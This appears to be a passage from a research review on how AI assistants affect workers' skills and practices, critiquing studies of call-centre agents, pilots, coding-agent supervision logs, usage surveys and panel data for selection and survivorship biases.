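Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used outages of an AI assistant to find out what customer-service agents had learned from it. They studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an early language model, and its training gave extra weight to chats by the company's best agents. It suggested replies and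 links to technical documents, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, and agents who never had it resolved 1.7. Part of that gap reflects who was given the assistant, since those agents already resolved 2.0 an hour before they got it. A difference-in-differences analysis, which also compared agents with the same number of months in the job, put the gain from the assistant at 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by about 30%. Agents with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months and no assistant. The company had too few trainers to give everyone access at once, so members of the same team started at different times. This allowed comparisons within teams, which are more convincing than comparisons between them.

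Those results all measure performance with the assistant. During outages, when the suggestions stopped, agents who had been using the assistant still did better than they had before they got it. The improvement was greatest among those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence of durable learning.

Disruption cannot explain that gain. Losing a tool without warning in the middle of a conversation should make people do worse for a while, as may have happened in the fractions trials, so a gain despite the interruption is stronger evidence than a gain on a test people had prepared for. Ordinary experience is a more serious alternative explanation. New agents improve quickly anyway, so comparing them with their own past scores would credit the assistant with some of that improvement. The adjustment for months in the job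 accounts for this, provided that agents without the assistant show how fast the others would have learned without it. The link between the gain and following suggestions is weaker evidence of cause, because agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions and the keenest learners may have followed them most.

Outages are also a limited test of unaided skill. They cover only the problems customers happen to bring while the tool is down, and because it is back within hours, they cannot show what agents retain after a month without it. The result also does not show that agents kept every skill they had before. The most skilled agents gained little from the assistant, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly while they used it, yet they followed its suggestions more over time. That is a possible sign of declining judgment, which an average across all agents during outages would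 not reveal.

Other employers could copy the method with the logs they already have, but it works best where the work can't be postponed. Support staff have to keep answering customers' chats during an outage, whereas programmers whose coding agent is down can take a break or pick an easy task. The work programmers do during the outage would then be a biased sample, much like the tasks that METR's developers were willing to submit.

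### Pilots' hand skills and thinking skills

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer than doctors or call-centre agents have worked with AI. The contrast between rusty manual skills and weakened thinking comes from an experiment by Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away one automated system after another.

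With the autopilot and its guidance display off, the pilots flew by hand reasonably well. During the arrival phase they left the assigned course once in 48 assignments and strayed from the assigned speed seven times, compared with four times under full automation. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. All but one pilot still remembered how to tune the old radio equipment, but seven of the 16 misplaced the point where they should have broken off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the whole exercise without an error.

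The researchers also disabled the system that warns of failing instruments, then made some instruments fail. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter. Five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times.

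Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. Their errors may therefore reflect lost skill, or navigation and diagnosis may be difficult tasks on which pilots always made more mistakes. Without an earlier test, Casner and colleagues rely on a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated considerably. This shows that the two kinds of skill fade at different rates without any practice, but pilots of automated aircraft get some practice every week.

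The pilots also got more practice at flying by hand than at navigating. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, although only two also turned off the guidance display. None ever practised navigating without the computer. What pilots still do on the job may therefore explain part of the contrast between their hand skills and thinking skills.

Casner and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the flight computer on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Automation is supposed to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight, and perhaps those who do so keep their navigation skill while others lose it. But the study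 had only 16 pilots and one session, so it could equally be that conscientious pilots both pay closer attention and navigate better.

Similarly, in the Polish colonoscopy data, doctors failed to get the camera to the end of the bowel in 4 of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 8 of 648 afterwards, so their handling of the instrument remained almost perfect. They became worse at noticing abnormalities, the task the AI had taken on.

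### Why a skill might fade in one job and last in another

The contrast between the call centre and the Polish clinics may be due to what users could learn from each tool. The agents' assistant supplied finished sentences and solutions modelled on those of the best colleagues, and an agent who had sent a good answer forty times would still know it when the assistant was unavailable. A polyp detector marks a spot, from which a doctor can learn what a flat, pale polyp looks like, but not how to search the next fold of the bowel. Learning from the markers may be how the better Japanese doctors improved.

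They may even discourage it. Searching a healthy bowel and monitoring a flight computer both require keeping watch while almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge had already observed that people do this badly once a machine shares the job. Chat work doesn't allow the same lapse, because a customer is waiting and the agent has to read each suggestion before sending it. If this explanation is right, the risk depends less on how much the tool helps than on whether a person can stop paying attention without anything going visibly wrong.

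Differences in feedback support the same conclusion. A support agent usually learns within the hour whether the customer's problem is solved, but a doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out, so nothing prompts the doctor to improve if they start searching less carefully.

Experience doesn't consistently predict who gains and who loses in these studies. The call centre's newcomers benefited most, and the Polish doctors, who got worse, were all veterans. But in the Japanese colonoscopy study, the stronger doctors improved. In the Norwegian one, inexperienced doctors did better with AI but had no clear advantage after it was gone, so having a lot to learn isn't enough for lasting gains, though it may be necessary.

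These explanations are guesses based on a few cases that differ in many ways, including what researchers measured. Speed in a chat and vigilance in a bowel examination might change differently whatever the tool. A fairer test would keep the job the same and vary the tool, as the Turkish school experiment did with its two chatbots. One group of doctors could use a detector that marks polyps immediately, and another could use one that waits until the doctor has finished inspecting a stretch of bowel and then shows what they missed. The second detector would leave the searching to the doctor and provide the feedback that the job lacks. If attention and feedback matter most, the second group should do better when both detectors are switched off.

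## Usage logs and workplace telemetry

Companies that make AI assistants hold records of millions of people's work, sometimes going back years. Nobody has to give up AI to appear in these records, so they include the heavy users whom METR struggled to recruit. But unlike the workers in the Microsoft Copilot trial, most of these people decided for themselves when to start, how to use the assistant and when to stop. The records also mostly cover work done with the assistant available, so they are much better evidence about practices than about skill.

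### Two years of typing and deleting

JetBrains sells code editors and an AI assistant that works inside them. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 151.9 million actions that these editors recorded on 800 developers' devices between October 2022 and October 2024. Four of the paper's six authors worked for JetBrains. The study compared 400 AI users, who had used the JetBrains assistant at least once every month from April to October 2024, with 400 non-users, who had never used it.

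The researchers counted five kinds of action per device per month and fitted the same model to each:

monthly count = a + b × user + c × month + d × user × month + device + error

Here "user" is 1 for AI users and 0 for non-users, and "month" runs from 0 in October 2022 to 23 in September 2024. The device term accounts for people who always type a lot or a little. The coefficient c is the non-users' trend, and d is the users' trend minus c. Monthly typing rose by 587 characters each month for users and 75 for non-users, so d was 512. Over 23 months, the gap between the groups grew by 512 × 23, or about 11,800 characters a month.

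| Monthly count | AI users, change per month | Non-users, change per month | Growth of the gap over 23 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | about 11,800 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | about 2,200 |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 | about 11, if the users' trend is zero |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | about 14 |
| Switches back to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 | about 320 |

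Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI users write more code and discard more of it. For every 100-character increase in monthly typing, deletions rose by about 17 among AI users and 10 among non-users. This would suggest more rework if both groups had started with the same ratio of deletions to typing. But if AI users had always deleted 17 times per 100 characters, they would show the same increase just by typing more.

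It is also odd that people typed more when they had an assistant that writes code. It is unclear from the paper's description whether the count includes text the assistant inserted. If it does, part of the increase is the assistant's work. Otherwise, AI users were typing more themselves than before and had not lost practice in that part of the job.

Sergeyuk and colleagues also surveyed 62 developers who used AI, recruited separately from the people in the logs. Most thought AI had made them more productive (82.3%) and that they spent less time coding (56.5%). About half had noticed no change in how often they edited code (50%) or switched between tasks (53.2%). The researchers interpret the contrast with the logs as a sign that AI changes work in ways developers don't fully notice.

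A simpler explanation may be that some of the changes were too small to notice. If an AI user's window switches rose by 6.4 each month, after 23 months they would be making about 147 more a month than at the start, or seven more per working day. By the same calculation, they would be pasting from outside the editor about once more per day. Someone asked about either could reasonably answer "no change". Deletions rose by more than 100 per working day, which people might notice, and 43.5% of respondents said they edited more, while 6.5% said they edited less.

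### How JetBrains' AI users differed from non-users

Selecting AI users for continued use could by itself create a difference in trends. AI users had to be working in the editor in each of the last seven months, but non-users had to be active only in October 2022 and October 2024. The researchers entered a zero for any action a person didn't perform in a given month. Suppose everyone types 10,000 characters in a month of work and takes one month in ten off. Both groups average 9,000 characters a month until April 2024. From then on, AI users average 10,000, because the selection rule excludes anyone who took one of those months off. A straight line fitted to their 24 months would rise by about 47 characters a month, even though nobody had changed how they work.

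That is less than a tenth of the observed difference, but the rule also selects for people whose workload was growing. An AI user who moved into management would probably miss a month and drop out of the study. A developer who had never tried the assistant could make the same move and stay in the comparison group by opening the editor once in October 2024.

The non-users may have been using other AI tools. Among the 62 survey respondents, 42 used ChatGPT, 29 used GitHub Copilot and only 23 used the JetBrains assistant. Any of the other 39 who had never tried the JetBrains assistant would have counted as non-users in the logs. Sergeyuk and colleagues assume that developers who wanted AI in their editor would at least have tried the built-in assistant, which had a free trial. This assumption is less convincing for people who were happy with ChatGPT in a browser. If many of the non-users were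 using other AI tools, the study compared two groups of AI users, and the difference between working with and without AI could be larger or smaller than the one it found.

The model also doesn't account for when each person started using the assistant. The AI users' trend begins in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so it combines any growth before adoption with growth afterwards. If they were already typing more each month before adoption, the assistant can't have caused all of the increase. Since the logs are dated, researchers could compare each person's trend before and after first use.

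Like the analysis of the Polish colonoscopy data, the model uses one rate of change for everyone in a group, so it may understate the uncertainty. The difference in pasting (p = 0.03) is the least certain result. Sergeyuk and colleagues treat the differences between the groups as associations that may partly reflect who adopts AI.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Logs can also record how people oversee an assistant. Anthropic studied this in its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

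Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

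Anthropic attributes the gradual increase in auto-approval to steadily growing trust. But the average can rise gradually even if no individual user changed gradually. Auto-approval is a setting that people can turn on once and leave on, so the average rises smoothly if each person turns it on at a different point. Some may have wanted auto-approval from the first day and only later found out how to turn it on, as Anthropic partly acknowledges.

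The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. The analysis included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a person had to average about five a day. People who relied on an agent that much may have supervised it differently from the start.

Better models could also have made people more willing to leave the agent alone. Reaching 750 sessions takes time, so the most experienced users appear mainly in the later months, when newer models were available. Anthropic uses turn length to argue that better models aren't the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. This is some evidence that users or the product had changed too, but it concerns a tiny share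 of turns, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. To separate experience from model quality, researchers could compare new and experienced users of the same model in the same week.

Anthropic's main explanation for the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions is that experienced users supervise differently. They stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who switch to auto-approval also lose the chance to refuse an action before it happens, so they have to interrupt instead. Suppose that users interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with auto-approval, however experienced they are, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. Then the interruption rate is

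- 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% when 20% of sessions use auto-approval
- 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9% when 40% do.

The change of setting could therefore produce the whole rise without anyone becoming more attentive in either mode. But the example only works if the difference between the modes is very large, so other causes probably contributed. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input.

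The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how well people check an agent's work. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. To know whether experienced users catch more errors, researchers would need to know how many errors the agents made.

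Approval rates are also a poor measure of how much people check what an agent does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The company suspects that many people approve individual actions by reflex. If so, users who turned on auto-approval gave up a check they had hardly been using. But a careful person whose agent mostly asks to do harmless things would also approve nearly everything.

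On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Figures for how often people work without manual approval aren't comparable before and after this change, because many users will now do so without having chosen to. Any long-running measure of work practices can have this problem when a company redesigns its product.

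### Do experienced users get better results?

In *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) asked whether people get more out of Claude as they gain experience. Using conversations from one week in February 2026, it compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

The experienced users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher. The gap fell to about 3 points when conversations were compared within the same narrow type of task, and was about 4 points after also accounting for model, language, type of use and country. So the tasks that experienced users choose explain only part of their advantage. Anthropic considers the rest consistent with learning by doing, but acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones and that the sample omits people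 who had signed up a year earlier and since quit.

Quitting alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that half of new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 40%, so the average is 55%. Within six months, 20% of the first half and 60% of the second half quit. Out of 100 people, 40 of the more successful and 20 of the less successful remain, and their average is

(40 × 70% + 20 × 40%) / 60 = 60%

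The average has risen by 5 points although nobody has improved. In general, if individual success rates stay the same,

rise in the average = covariance of success rate and chance of staying / average chance of staying

In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.03 by the average chance of staying, 0.6, gives 0.05. Comparing people on the same type of task doesn't remove this effect if some are better at that task from the start.

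Some evidence suggests that people who keep using a chatbot differ early on from those who stop. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, found that people whose first requests were more varied kept using the chatbot for longer. Each 0.01 increase in its measure of variety was associated with 4% to 6% more days of use. The finding shows that long-term users aren't a random sample of those who start, though it concerns how people phrase requests rather than how often they succeed.

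A company could check for survivorship bias by comparing long-term users with how they did in their own first month, and by looking up how successful the people who quit had been before they stopped. It could also report how many people quit. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) groups users by the month they started and reports how many in each group were active in each later month. These counts show how large the bias could be, but don't correct it.

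In the March report, experienced Claude users were more likely to work through a task with it step by step and less likely to hand the whole task over. This contrasts with the findings on coding agents, where experienced Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom. Months of use may lead people to delegate more to Claude Code and less to Claude, or different kinds of people may keep using each product.

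### Following the same people

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) separated change within individuals from change in who uses a chatbot. It followed 11,905 people who started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

Individual users changed little. Their sentence length, a rough measure of complexity, grew by 6% to 10%, and the share of their conversations that completed a task grew by 0% to 2%. Changes across all users over the same months were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large, and were already visible when the heavy users were new. A company that looked only at the overall trend, or only at its heaviest users, would have greatly overestimated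 how fast people were learning.

These results make survivorship and differences between early and late adopters more likely explanations for Anthropic's gap, but don't rule out learning. In 2024 most Bing Copilot users were looking up simple facts, which leaves less to learn than a long coding project does. Averages can also hide people who changed in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson note. Their measure of task completion was also weak, since two people who judged a sample of conversations agreed on only 62% of them. Anthropic's success rate relies on the same kind of judgment by a different model.

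Changes in who uses a product also complicate a newer log study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. These figures don't establish that programmers now spend less of their time debugging and so get less practice at it. The sample included about 235,000 people, with an average of fewer than two sessions each, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February alone. An influx of people who use the agent for writing and analysis would lower the share of debugging even if every programmer debugged as much as before.

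The same study found that sessions where the user seemed expert succeeded more often. By its strictest measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than the other way round, which may depend on how well the session was going. The result suggests that subject knowledge remains useful when working with an agent, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

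Workplace records make it easier to follow individuals. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between early and late adopters, but the tools and the company were also changing. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People therefore have to decide what to leave unread, and a log can show that someone skipped a document but not whether skipping it was a mistake.

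### Linking logs to tests without AI

If an AI agent does two people's debugging, their usage logs could be identical even if one has forgotten how to debug and the other debugs as well as ever. To learn about skill, researchers have to link the logs to tasks people did without AI. Logs from a single product also miss work that people do in other programs, on paper or with a competitor's assistant.

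In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and enter contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users are unsupervised and in practice can use whatever AI they like. Yao matched some of them to participants in the finals of two international contests, one for university teams and one for school students. These finals are held in person under supervision, and AI is prohibited.

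The practice records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from three signs: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick corrections after an error. Among people who did not appear in the records of the AI-free contests, those who showed these signs more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved less. Each standard deviation of difference was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among people who did appear in those records, the relationship was weaker and could be due to chance. In the university contest, those who had started in the AI era and shifted further toward AI-like practice tended to be on higher-scoring teams (p = 0.055).

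Yao suggests that some people use AI to support practice and others use it to replace practice, and that the qualifying rounds, which also prohibit AI, filter out the second group. This fits the experiments in which the effect of an assistant depended on how people used it. But programmers may also solve problems at the first attempt because they are stronger or pick easier problems. The shift toward these signs didn't clearly coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces ratings also come from unsupervised contests, so they are an imperfect measure of unaided skill.

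Selection could explain the positive result among finalists. Someone who replaced much of their practice with AI and still qualified may have been unusually talented, and talent would also raise their team's score. Yao's data still address the question more directly than any count of keystrokes or approvals, because the supervised finals measure performance that the assistant cannot have produced.

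### Privacy and access to the data

The most useful records for studying gradual change are also the most sensitive. Researchers need to link one person's sessions over many months, and the longer that history gets, the easier it may be to identify the person. A record of how closely an employee checks AI output could also affect their career if a manager saw it.

Companies release little of their usage data. JetBrains' confidentiality rules prevented Sergeyuk and colleagues from sharing the raw logs, so outsiders can check their statistical output but cannot try a different selection rule. Hicke and Tomlinson could report only averages over more than 200 users. They repeated their analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free chatbot access. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so someone who changes networks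 looks like one user who quit and another who joined. WildChat's users also resembled Bing Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical users.

Most of these studies therefore come from companies that examine their own products and choose which questions to ask. An AI company has more reason to ask whether experienced customers succeed more often than whether they have become worse at working alone. The results can still be right, and several of them are unflattering.

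Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing any of them. They wrote questions, Claude answered the questions for each conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and material that might help people misuse Claude, but the contracts left the researchers free to publish unwelcome findings. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data.

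This arrangement lets outsiders ask their own questions but makes mistakes hard to find. A badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong categories, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the error. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive. Two months of conversations would be too short to show much gradual change, even if the researchers could follow individuals.

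However, usage can be linked to outside information. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to a sample of up to 20 sessions per person, using methods meant to protect their privacy. Those who delegated most to Claude felt that their skills were becoming more valuable. With participants' consent, a company could use the same method to link months of usage to scores on a test taken without AI help, and invite both current users and people who had stopped using the assistant.

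## Surveys that return to the same people

Usage logs don't record why people use an assistant, how much they trust it, or what they do after closing it, so researchers have to ask them. Most surveys are done once, but in a panel study researchers survey the same people again months or years later.

### What a second round adds

Suppose 30% of a firm's employees say in January that they always check the assistant's output, and 30% say the same in December. The same people may still be checking, or all of them may have stopped while others started. A survey can distinguish these cases only if it returns to the same people. *Current and Future Use of Large Language Models for Knowledge Work* (2025) surveyed 216 workers and then, a year later, a new sample of 107. If the two groups answer differently, either the work has changed or different kinds of people responded.

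A panel also needs fewer people to measure an average change. With n people in each round and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the change is

- √(2σ² / n) for two separate samples
- √(2σ²(1 − r) / n) for a panel,

where r is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, found a correlation of 0.75 between people's motives for using AI in one summer and the next. At that level, a panel of 100 people is as precise as two separate samples of 400.

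Surveying the same people again also helps establish the order of events. If workers lose confidence in their own writing only after they start using an assistant more, the loss of confidence can't have caused the extra use. Researchers who know whom they asked can also link the answers to other records, such as pay or test results.

### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) built their panel from government records. Working with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 people, or 22%, gave complete answers each time. All worked in one of 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as accounting, teaching and software development. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

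The survey answers show large changes in practice. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily, compared with 93% and 28% where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained people. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers did not promote them, and roughly 17% had where employers did. Reviewing the quality of AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

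These reports of new tasks come from a single round of questions. Respondents had not listed their tasks before ChatGPT, so managers who used to correct junior colleagues' drafts may disagree about whether correcting AI drafts is a new task.

In late 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than similar non-users at workplaces without encouragement. For users whose employers didn't encourage it, the gap was 4%. Pay records show that both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but researchers with only a one-off survey might have attributed them to chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how users' and non-users' outcomes changed after that date. They made similar comparisons between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't.

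| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Users' earnings and recorded hours | Close to zero, with effects above 2% ruled out |
| Total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots | Close to zero, with effects above 2% ruled out |
| Early-career workers' share of jobs at those workplaces | Close to zero, with effects above a third of a percentage point ruled out |
| Users' hours in their most recent occupation | Up by about 4% of a full-time job by December 2024 |

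The 2% limit on earnings comes from a model that also subtracts a separate time trend for users, whose pay was already growing slightly faster than other people's. Subtracting this trend can also remove part of an effect that builds up gradually. Without the subtraction, the month-by-month estimates still rule out changes in earnings above 3%. Daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day had no detectable gain either.

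Flat pay is weak evidence about workers' skill, because employers mostly see work done with AI help. Recorded hours would also miss people who get more done in the same working day. The records end before coding agents came into wide use.

The figures for early-career workers are more relevant to never-skilling, since many people learn in junior jobs. Their share of jobs in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. Even if the share fell at each of them by a third of a point, the most the estimates allow, that would explain only about 0.14 points of the decline (0.43 × 0.33). Chatbot adoption had therefore removed few of these jobs through 2024. The data don't show how much people were still learning in them.

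The records show one clear link, between chatbot use and changes of occupation, but it's unclear which led to the other. Humlum and Vestergaard note that chatbots may have helped people move into new kinds of work, or that people who had just moved may have turned to chatbots to cope. Their survey didn't record when each person started using a chatbot, so that date isn't known as precisely as the job changes, which are recorded monthly.

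### Motives and problematic use a year later

Developers in METR's study refused to work without AI, but this doesn't show that they had a habit beyond what the tool's benefits would explain. Suh and colleagues studied something closer to such a habit, problematic use, which they define as a pattern of use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. They looked at AI use in general rather than at work.

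The participants came from a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. One group used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal matters such as stress, and the other carried on as usual. Of the 149 people who finished, 114 answered a further survey in August 2025. The researchers compared the motives people gave at the end of the experiment with their problematic use a year later.

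People with stronger motives for use scored higher on problematic use. After adjustment for age, education and mental health, a difference of one standard deviation in overall motivation was associated with a difference of about 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This held whether people wanted to escape problems, find company, be entertained or get things done. The sample was too small to show which motive mattered most. Problematic use was rare, with an average score of 1.62 and only seven people above the midpoint.

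The study may understate how common the problem is. The 35 people who didn't return were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

A bigger limitation is that Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in 2025. Someone who already had trouble controlling their use in 2024 may have reported strong motives then because of it. Motives also changed little over the year, so the 2024 answers are partly a proxy for the 2025 answers, which predicted problematic use better. Asking about motives may still help identify people at risk, but the study can't show that motives lead to problematic use.

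The same caution applies to the finding that what people used AI for mattered more than how often they used it. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency. But people reported their motivation, purposes and frequency of use in the same survey as their problematic use. The questions about purpose and problematic use also overlap, because the original scale treats turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of a problem.

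The experiment allows a cleaner comparison. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference between people who had been told to use a chatbot for personal matters and those who hadn't. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about half a standard deviation. Five weeks of daily use probably had no large lasting effect, though the study could have missed a modest one.

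People don't necessarily rely more on an assistant over time. For *When efficiency meets fulfillment*, Kobiella, Mitrevska and colleagues (2025) went back to knowledge workers from an earlier study after a year. According to Suh and colleagues, these workers had moved from experimenting with language models to using them more selectively, guided by efficiency, control and fulfillment. If people keep doing the parts of a job they enjoy, they also keep practising them, and a forecast extrapolated from the enthusiasm of the first few weeks would overstate the loss of skill. But people may also hand over work they need to stay good at. A lawyer may keep the negotiating and hand over the tedious reading of contracts, even though she needs that skill to catch the assistant's errors.

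### Cross-lagged models

When a panel measures both use and skill in every round, researchers can check which one predicts later change in the other. A cross-lagged model does this with two equations, where the small numbers stand for the first and second rounds:

skill₂ = a + b × skill₁ + c × use₁ + error

use₂ = d + e × use₁ + f × skill₁ + error

The coefficient c shows whether, among people with the same first score, those who used the assistant more scored higher or lower the second time. The coefficient f shows whether, among people who started with the same level of use, those with lower scores later used it more. Suh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues applied a cross-lagged model to adolescents' mental health and dependence on AI, either of which could plausibly affect the other.

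A negative c with an f of zero looks like proof that use causes skill loss. Yet the model can produce a negative c when nobody's skill has changed at all. Suppose weaker workers use the assistant more, so that use has a correlation of −0.3 with test scores in both rounds. Luck on the day limits the correlation between a person's two scores to 0.7. With all variables measured in standard deviations,

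c = (−0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ −0.10

The first test measures skill imperfectly. If a heavy user and a light user of AI assistants get the same first score, the heavy user is more likely to have been lucky, since heavy users are weaker on average. That luck doesn't carry over to the next test, so the heavy user's score tends to drop. Longer tests reduce this drop but don't remove it.

With three or more rounds, researchers can also compare people with themselves. They estimate each person's usual level of use and skill, then test whether someone who uses the assistant more than usual in one round scores below her usual level in the next. This controls for lasting differences between people but not for changes in their circumstances. If a firm moves a lawyer to routine contracts, the new assignment may lead her to use the assistant more in the spring and make her worse at complex contracts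 by the autumn. Because her use rose first, it could be mistaken for the cause of the decline.

The gap between rounds also matters. If skill drops in the first two months of use and then levels off, an annual survey of established users will show almost no further change, and the estimate of c will be close to zero despite the earlier loss. Researchers could get stronger evidence about cause by randomly encouraging some panel members to work without the assistant one day a week.

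### Asking only once

One-off surveys can cover many kinds of work quickly. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe three tasks each. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%). They were less likely to say so when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were more confident that they could do it themselves.

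In the survey by Lee and colleagues, greater confidence in the AI was associated with less checking. Automation bias would often produce this pattern, but so would good judgment if people trusted the AI on tasks it did well. The survey can't distinguish the two because it didn't measure whether the output was right. It also can't show whether growing confidence leads people to check less, because it compares different people and tasks at one time. A panel survey could ask the same people about the same kind of task every few months to see whether confidence rises before checking falls. It could also keep following people who stop using AI, whom Lee and colleagues left out by recruiting only weekly users.

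In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

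A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is a plausible change in practice, and scientists can probably tell whether they have one. But they had to recall the change, and a backlog can grow for reasons other than AI use, such as a cut in laboratory funding. Asking the same scientists twice how many untested hypotheses they currently have would measure the change directly. Comparing them with scientists who don't use AI could show how much of it would have happened anyway.

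Estimates of time saved are less reliable, because they depend on how long the work would have taken without AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight hours a week or more. These workers accounted for more than half of all the reported hours saved, so if many of them exaggerated, the total could be far too high. The finding that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly is more reliable, since people know whether they use it.

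### Why people misjudge their own skill loss

People who always use an assistant may not notice that a skill has faded, because they rarely find out how well they now work alone and may misremember how well they did before. The developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI even on tasks they had just finished.

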